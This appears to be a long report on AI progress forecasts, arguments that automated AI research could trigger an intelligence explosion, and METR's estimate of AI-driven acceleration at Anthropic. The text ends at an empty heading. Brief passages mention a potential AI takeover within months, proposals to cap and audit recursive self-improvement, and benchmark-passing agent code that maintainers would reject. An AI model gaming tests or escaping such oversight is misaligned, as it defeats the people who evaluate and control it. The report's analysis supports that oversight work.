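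Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. All of the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, depending on the forecaster. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

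They tried several ways of extrapolating to SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
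| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the methods use Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate of its acceleration, so an error in either would change several rows at once. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. With the same 80% share, the low end implies that AI is speeding up progress by only about 1.2x, which is much less unlikely under the August model.

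The February 2027 date in the last row needs particular care. To get it, the forecasters discarded every simulation that didn't reproduce the 1.7x. The few that remained had inputs that happened to favour very rapid automation, and in the median one, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. This procedure is correct if the model is sound and only its inputs were uncertain. But the odds against the 1.7x were 25 to 1 under the model, so the model itself may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations aren't a reliable guide to what comes next. The forecasters looked for the cause of the miss but couldn't reach strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to match an acceleration of 1.2x in May, the date for SAR moved later.

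Even so, the update doesn't depend on that row. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives 2027 without assuming any further acceleration from AI, and even the method with the latest forecast gives mid-2028 or earlier. A sceptic has to argue that the recent acceleration is smaller than METR thinks or that it won't last.

### The group's grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also uses its 2025 story to make forecasts. It compares real events with the story and estimates how fast real progress is relative to the story's timeline. If the story places an event 18 months after publication and real progress is 75% as fast, the event should happen 24 months after publication.

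The first grading found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that this average relied mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that uplift, which is much closer to the story's subject, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue had reached 80%, and one of the graders replied that it had since overtaken the prediction.

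By August the overall figure was 70 to 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The group attributed part of the uplift shortfall to having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. It had also dropped some older predictions from the list, so the August figure is not fully comparable with the first one.

Some of the story's political predictions hadn't come true. In its mid-2026 section, China's government brings its AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the forecasters saw no sign that this had happened. They also doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the level of security the story gives OpenBrain. Their forecast of the technological race was more accurate. The story puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the ECI showed a gap of about four months.

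The first grading found that AI was speeding up research far less than the story had predicted. In November that result reversed. If METR's estimate is right, AI is already speeding up progress as much as the story predicted for five months later. This could be a real surge, but no company publishes consistent measurements of research speed over time, and the group has revised its estimates of past values as well as present ones.

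### Reasons to expect later dates

METR lists reasons why its time horizons don't carry over to ordinary jobs. Its human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee would often finish much sooner. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much office work involves other people and changing goals. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

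Ramez Naam has used internal company data to try to measure the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and inside companies. He estimates that the tasks AI completes with 80% success are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure in AI's favour to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests.

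Familiarity with the work explains part of this. An expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would reduce Naam's gaps to between three and four times. A constant gap only delays a forecast, and a fourfold gap delays it by two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. But staff may give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate while the models improve, so his data aren't enough to determine how fast ability is growing. Even so, they make it risky to assume that a model with a benchmark horizon of one month can replace an employee for a month.

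The trend might also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same January 2026 figures, links the rapid growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold at little cost, but once the share reaches half, the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. For this reason, the post predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's chart can't show whether a slowdown has started, because its tasks are too easy for the latest models, but the November evidence from Anthropic suggests that it hasn't so far.

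Kwa built his simpler model to see how much of the forecast still holds without the most debatable assumptions. It has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons or research taste. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly, people have to do only the rest, and research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. In Kwa's model, the share of tasks AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it. He assumed AI could already do between a quarter and half of the tasks in January 2026, and the median simulation passes 99% around 2032.

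Kwa calls his inputs "basically educated guesses" and spent about 15 hours on the project, so the exact year deserves little weight. The result is still useful to both sides because it is several years later than the AI Futures Project's November forecast but doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

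Older models of this kind went wrong because of a single input. In a comment under the grading by Lifland and Kokotajlo, a reader recalled that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power fairly well. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%, which made their dates too late. The AI Futures Project's old model left out diminishing returns, which made its dates too early.

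Mowshowitz gives SAR in 2027 a slightly lower chance than the group does. He writes in thezvi that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can change the date dramatically, and that past observations are too noisy to measure the acceleration well. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, "but not shocked", to reach the end of 2028 without anything close to an SAR. He also thinks many people needed METR's report only because they had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace, and that they should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

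## The argument that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence

AI research is cognitive work, so an AGI could do it. Many forecasters therefore expect superintelligence to follow AGI within months or a few years. Whether they are right depends largely on whether AI can improve its own software faster than further improvements become harder to find. The published estimates suggest that it probably can, but their ranges are wide and they mostly leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

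### From Good to Forethought

The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) quotes the passage and works out what kinds of growth such a process could produce.

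Good's machine is already superintelligent when the explosion begins, so his version doesn't cover the step from AGI to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom covered that step in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called "recalcitrance". Once AI supplies most of the effort, each improvement adds to that effort, so the growth of intelligence accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

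Tom Davidson has tried to estimate that balance from data. He works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if a company had AI that could do all AI research but never got another chip. They define software as everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. An explosion that needs only better software avoids a common objection to Good's argument, that factories can't make better chips fast enough.

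In its current form, the argument has five premises:

1. AGI can do all the work of AI research.
2. A company can run a great many copies of it, faster than people can work.
3. The extra research improves software by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
4. Scarce computing power and slow training runs don't hold the research back.
5. AI doesn't reach a ceiling near human level.

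An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising. Someone who accepts that huge numbers of AGIs could do research might still expect the pace to jump once and then stay level.

### Uneven abilities

AGI can do AI research almost by definition, but a real system may be very good at most research tasks and poor at a few. If people still have to do 10% of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, by the same arithmetic as in Kwa's model.

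People were still doing important parts of AI R&D in August 2026. They chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

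They still expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. The work is almost entirely digital, many of its results have a clear score, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. AI has already found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did. Another AI system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

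Chan and colleagues cite an economic model that Davidson built with three co-authors as evidence that a few hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an explosion. In the model, progress can still explode if AI takes over research on both software and chips fast enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate, so the model only shows that an explosion is possible.

Even fully automating AI research might not lead to superintelligence as people usually understand it. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, disputes what he calls almost the default story, that AI superhuman at everything will arrive soon after AI takes over research. Ord gives a reason to share Reed's doubts. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Performance may level off on tasks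 without such a check, even with unlimited computing power. Automated research might then produce AI that is superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at running a hospital.

Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. He writes in thezvi that once a company has a superhuman AI researcher, it can use that system to build better AI and will "quickly end up with" AI that beats experts at everything. His argument is strongest if AI needs better training methods to improve in other fields, because automated researchers would be working on those methods. It is weaker if AI needs experience that nobody has recorded. AI's uneven abilities are therefore a good reason to expect narrow superintelligence well before general superintelligence, but not a reason to expect slow progress in mathematics or programming.

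### Millions of researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI systems one company could run as researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could generate about 20 million working days of research every day. The team allows for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

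The calculation generously assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than current models, and that the company would use all of its capacity for these researchers, leaving none for customers. But even 1% of the low estimate would be 20,000 researchers working around the clock.

The AI workforce would also grow. The price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and better software accounts for a substantial part of the fall. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, this pace would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

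But a workforce a thousand times larger won't make a thousand times as much progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems have to be solved in order. Copies of a single model may be especially likely to have the same ideas. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers might never be able to replace one brilliant one.

Chan and colleagues reply that if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically, so adding researchers should speed it up. Running each AI faster also avoids some of the coordination problem, because one researcher thinking ten times as fast doesn't duplicate work the way ten researchers might. The objection means the speed-up is likely to be much smaller than the increase in the number of researchers, but a large one-off jump still looks plausible.

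### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have found that it takes more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress in farming, drug development and computer hardware, because people make the easy discoveries first. If AI software follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more work than the last. An intelligence explosion is possible only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

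Economists summarise this contest with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers.

For efficiency to double again, the total research effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before it, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the change in time:

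time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 1.5, each takes 79% as long as the last, so a first doubling of three months is followed by doublings of about 2.4 and 1.9 months. At that rate, even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time, 3 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 14.5 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and progress gradually slows.

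The table starts every case with a three-month doubling:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 13 years | No limit |
| 1.0 | The same | 30 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 13 months | 14.5 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 10 months | 11 months |

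AI progress would be quite similar for the first year or two whether r is exactly 1 or just above it. To predict whether AI will improve a thousandfold within three years, one therefore needs to know whether r is well below 1, but not whether it is 1.0 or 1.2.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading system at a constant level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They found that software in several fields has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so r is probably above 1.

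Chan and colleagues use newer estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. At 0.38, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last, and at 3.21 it would take less than two-thirds as long. The data make an explosion more likely than not if AI does all the research and nothing else limits progress, but they are also compatible with progress that slows quickly.

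Chan and colleagues used the central values to estimate how quickly AI progress would accelerate. Their slightly richer model replaces r with λ (lambda), which measures how much faster progress gets when there are more researchers, and β (beta), which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives r. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training, AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

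The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that it less than doubles the pace because people get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. On the other hand, the timetable assumes that progress starts at today's pace, with no immediate jump when millions of AI researchers arrive. Including that jump would shorten the timetable.

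A more fundamental problem with the estimates is that the data come from a period when companies were also rapidly increasing their computing power, and some software improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones otherwise. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas may therefore have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower for a company with a fixed supply of chips.

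Errors in the other direction are also likely. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have been very important lately. Ho and Whitfill also measure the number of researchers by how many people publish papers, which could push r up or down. Economists have tested their models of research on technologies that improved by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether the equations still hold when progress is many times faster.

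### Where the idealised series breaks

An endless series of doublings within 14.5 months would mean infinite efficiency, which is impossible. Few people who use these equations expect that. Most think the curve could hold for a while before something interrupts it, and the practical question is how far AI would advance before then.

Ord thinks the interruption is likely to come from the time each loop takes, from one AI to its improved successor. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new model arrives only when someone has designed and trained it. A loop can last decades if it requires replacing the machines that make chips, months if it requires training a new model, or seconds if an AI is only rewriting the software around itself. The shortest loops change too little to sustain an explosion on their own. He proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the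 loops shrink towards zero fast enough, and he thinks it highly unlikely that they could become arbitrarily short.

A minimum loop time would keep progress from becoming infinitely fast, but progress could still be extremely fast. If each doubling in the series with r = 1.5 needed one loop, and a loop took at least a month, progress would stop accelerating after about ten months. Efficiency would then double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year. With a three-month minimum, progress would never accelerate, and efficiency would grow 16-fold a year. At today's 4.5-month doubling time, it grows about sixfold a year.

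Ord expects an explosion to have three phases. Growth speeds up while AI takes over the research and the loops get shorter, continues at a high but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. Rising growth rates are therefore not evidence that progress is heading for infinity. If an AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continued, its ability would grow extremely fast but remain finite at every date.

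He also points out that most of these models describe efficiency, not intelligence. A thousandfold gain lets a company run a thousand times as many AGIs, which isn't the same as one AI that understands things no person can. Companies could instead use the gains to train smarter AIs, but nobody knows how much smarter a given gain would make them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency whichever way the gains are used, and they call that assumption "potentially questionable". Not knowing how efficiency translates into intelligence is a serious gap in an argument that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence.

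### Experiments, chips and training runs

Limited computing power is probably the strongest objection to the argument. Automated researchers can think of a new training method using very few chips, but they usually have to train a model to find out whether it works. A company with ten million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips would have far more ideas than it could test.

More efficient software would not solve the problem if experiments had to grow along with the company's largest training runs. If an experiment must use at least 1% of the computing power of the largest run to be convincing, then the computing power for one large run is enough for at most a hundred such experiments, however many researchers the company has. Better software makes the experiments and the large runs more powerful in the same proportion, so the limit stays at a hundred. According to Chan and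 colleagues, the limited data available suggest that a software explosion is not possible if experiments do have to grow in this way.

It is unclear whether experiments have to grow. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at it. If an experiment needed only a thousandth of the compute of a large run instead of a hundredth, the same budget would pay for ten times as many experiments. But some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and a company may have to pay for the large run to find out. Eth and Davidson expect that workarounds exist and note that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper in the past. However, companies also had more chips each year to check the results at full scale, which makes that record less reassuring.

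Training runs take time as well as chips. The longest now last three months or more. If each improvement in AI required a new run of that length, a company could make at most four improvements a year, no matter how fast its AI researchers could think.

Companies have ways around this. They can keep improving a finished model with further training, which takes less time than starting again, or use efficiency gains to shorten the next run. But a company that uses a twofold gain to halve the length of a run can't use the same gain to train a much better model, so each run brings a smaller improvement. Chan and colleagues conclude that it's unclear how much these workarounds can help.

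Data could also run short. Text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But models can learn mathematics and programming by practising on problems that a computer marks. They can learn much of AI research the same way, since an AI can change its own training code and measure whether the result is better.

Assuming a fixed number of chips is pessimistic, because AI companies keep buying more and AI already helps to design them. In practice, software and hardware would improve together. This weakens the case against an intelligence explosion, but it also makes the explosion depend on factories and power stations, which take years to build.

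### Ceilings and the physical world

If AI stopped improving soon after it reached human level, an automated laboratory would run out of things to discover. Progress is unlikely to stop at human level, since evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and power it with food. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that leading models were already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics.

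An intelligence explosion could still stop short of perfect intelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best a neural network can do with a given amount of computing power and the limits of the available training data. Much of what a surgeon or diplomat knows has never been written down, so an explosion might end with a system that is well above human level in some fields but not in others.

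Other limits come from the physical world. Better reasoning can't make cells divide faster in a laboratory, and progress in biology may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments to test whether a model is right. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

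Such delays affect what superintelligence can do much more than when it arrives. The definition of ASI covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify before a drug it designed had gone through a clinical trial. The exception is knowledge that can only come from experiments, which even a very intelligent system would have to wait for.

### The 22-author paper

Until 2026, people who worried about AI risk made most of the case for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues brought it to a wider group. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed in a personal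 capacity. The paper came out on 28 September, and Olson (2026) reported on it for Axios the same day in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with an intelligence explosion but do not claim that one is certain. AI's contribution to research had not yet reached the level at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips, but the newest systems were probably getting close.

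Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm Forethought's argument. Its timetable also depends on a single set of estimates of r. The paper matters more as evidence of what senior people at AI companies are willing to sign, including proposals that could restrict their own employers.

The paper asks governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to limit the pace, and prepare emergency plans. Possible measures include placing outside auditors in companies and capping how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period. The paper recommends putting these in place early, because an intelligence explosion could be over before a legislature finished debating it. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

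### Estimates of the gap

Forecasters have measured the gap between AGI and superintelligence from different starting points:

| Forecast | Starting point | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | HLMI | AI vastly better than people at all tasks within two years | 10% (median answer) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | HLMI | Explosive technological progress worldwide within two years | 20% (median answer) |
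| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | More than three years of AI progress in under one year | About 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | More than ten years of AI progress in under one year | About 20% |
| Davidson's simple model, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if software alone can sustain an explosion | About a year |

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were much more sceptical than Davidson. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI is a higher bar than AGI and should leave a shorter step to superintelligence. They answered in 2016, before modern language models existed.

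In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts asked researchers to judge the argument that if AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Just over half thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

The figures from Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden, published in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, are informed guesses, and "three years of progress" means three years at recent rates. According to Chan and colleagues, in 2023 the best AI systems could complete research tasks that take an expert seconds, and by 2026 they could complete ones that take hours or days. Another advance of that size, starting from AI that already did all AI research, might well produce superintelligence. But no one has shown that it would, because nobody knows how many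 years of ordinary progress separate AI that can do all AI research from superintelligence.

The last row, from the November update by Lifland and colleagues, counts time from the present rather than from AGI. If the model's dates are late 2027 for superintelligence and earlier that year for a superhuman AI researcher, the gap between them is only months. That figure applies only if software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute.

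A median from the table would mean little because the starting points differ so much. For someone who thinks r is above 1 and experiments can stay small, one or two years is a reasonable central estimate. If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, progress would depend on the supply of chips, and the gap could last many years.

### The gradual view

For years before his warnings of November 2026, Paul Christiano was the best-known defender of a gradual transition. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone built an AI that transformed the world, someone would build one that was slightly worse but still extremely useful, and companies would already be using it everywhere. He predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

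A "gradual" transition would still be fast. For output to double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano argued that people would see the change coming, because AI would have large effects well before it became superintelligent.

His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is hard to reconcile with that prediction, and thezvi reports that he sees a potential AI takeover in as little as six to twelve months. If superintelligence came that soon and transformed the economy at once, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. He could still be right if superintelligence took several years to affect output, or if, as he thinks more likely, it doesn't arrive within the year. The general pattern he described has also held up, since each generation of models has been useful before a better one replaced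 it. He seems to have changed his mind mainly about how much warning the useful but weaker systems would give.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people work. After a method is invented, someone has to turn it into products, and organisations have to learn to use them. In settings such as hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm, caution and safety rules slow this down further.

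Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads is well supported, and it's a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would change within a year of AGI. It is less convincing as an objection to an intelligence explosion, which needs only one organisation to adopt the technology. An AI company can use its own model for research without persuading customers first, its staff know how to use it, and failed experiments don't put patients at risk as they can in medicine. Anthropic's models were already writing more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy and Davidson is right about software, an AI company could have superintelligence while most offices are still learning to use the previous year's models.

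## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

METR found, using Anthropic's internal data, that the company's pace roughly doubled in the year to October 2026 compared with the previous year and a half, mostly because of AI. An intelligence explosion would begin with a speed-up like this, but a one-time jump to a faster, steady pace would look the same in the data so far.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

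METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The team interviewed about fifteen staff members and saw data that AI companies normally keep secret. The list of this data, which Mowshowitz reprints in thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in each kind of training, headcount, the amount of code people wrote, and spending on AI agents. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

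METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it used Anthropic's models for free in this work. It also depends on AI companies for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. But its staff hadn't expected this result. They thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and much of AI's progress comes from adding computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

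### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, they gain almost as much in one year as they previously did in two.

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the noise in the data under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give point estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and a value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

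METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic's true rate of progress before October 2025 was about a third higher than its scores show, its recent growth would be only 1.4 times as fast as before, not 1.9.

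Three unreleased models in METR's data also affect the result. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7x in its document on Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer models. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models weaken this argument, but outsiders can't test them.

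Even if AECI were measured perfectly, it would leave out a lot of research, because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. These are also the tasks AI companies can train on most easily. Scores on such tasks can be misleading. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that a software project's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests in a popular programming benchmark.

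*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of part of METR's report, gives METR's reasons for thinking that 2x might instead be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. METR's overall judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks, is therefore a wider range of 1.3x to 3x.

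### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is a judgement, because nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical company that doesn't use AI. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

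New training methods can produce a speed-up of this size without help from AI. In an earlier acceleration, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at the time, so Epoch couldn't fully separate the causes. Anthropic's researchers may have found another such method in 2025 without Claude's help.

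The effect of AI alone depends on both of METR's uncertain numbers:

| Overall acceleration | Effect of AI, if it accounts for 80% | Effect of AI, if it accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.15x |
| 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.45x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 2x |

AI alone doubles the pace only in the bottom row, but it makes a noticeable difference to a leading AI company in every row.

### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity counts for little

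Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, employees using Mythos 5 had reported half that figure. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

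People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR gave experienced programmers real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. In a later study with some of the same people (METR, 2026), AI seemed to cut the time by 18%, though the margin of error included no benefit. The tools had probably improved, but that doesn't make self-reports more reliable.

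AI can also increase speed more than it increases value. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, someone might use AI to make twenty charts in an afternoon and honestly report a large speedup, even though without AI she would have made only the two she needed.

Even if AI makes one kind of work 12 times faster, the overall gain is much smaller when the rest of the job takes as long as before. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that half 12 times faster. A ten-hour task now takes her five hours and 25 minutes, so she is about 1.85 times as fast overall. To be 12 times as productive overall, she would also have to get through meetings, reading and thinking 12 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic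 employees 4x more productive* applies this test to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and finds it very unlikely that Anthropic met it.

Faster researchers then have to share a limited supply of chips. Greenblatt suggests this rough formula for the pace of research, relative to the pace without AI:

pace = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, researchers who work 1.85 times as fast make progress 1.4 times as fast. Researchers who worked 12 times as fast at everything would make progress almost four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. So if the formula is roughly correct, the polls, taken literally, and METR's estimate can't both be right.

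### An estimate from lines of code

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) worked out what this would imply for researchers' productivity.

He started with a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else she does. If the two matter equally and AI helps only with code, output is multiplied by the square root of the increase in code. With eight times as much code, a researcher would get 2.83 times as much done. He then varied how easily code can substitute for other work and found that the answer barely changed. By Greenblatt's formula, a 2.83-fold increase in output implies progress about 1.77 times as fast.

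That is very close to the 1.7x that METR's figures imply for AI alone. But the figures agree only if every line of code is as useful as before, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase in code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and when code is easy to produce, people are tempted to write things they don't need. If today's code is 1.8 times as long for the same purpose, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and a researcher's gain is 2.1x, which gives a pace of about 1.5x. Kwa settled on a central estimate of 2.5x for researchers. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed, and one objected to such a large change of mind based on a single measure.

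### What Anthropic removed

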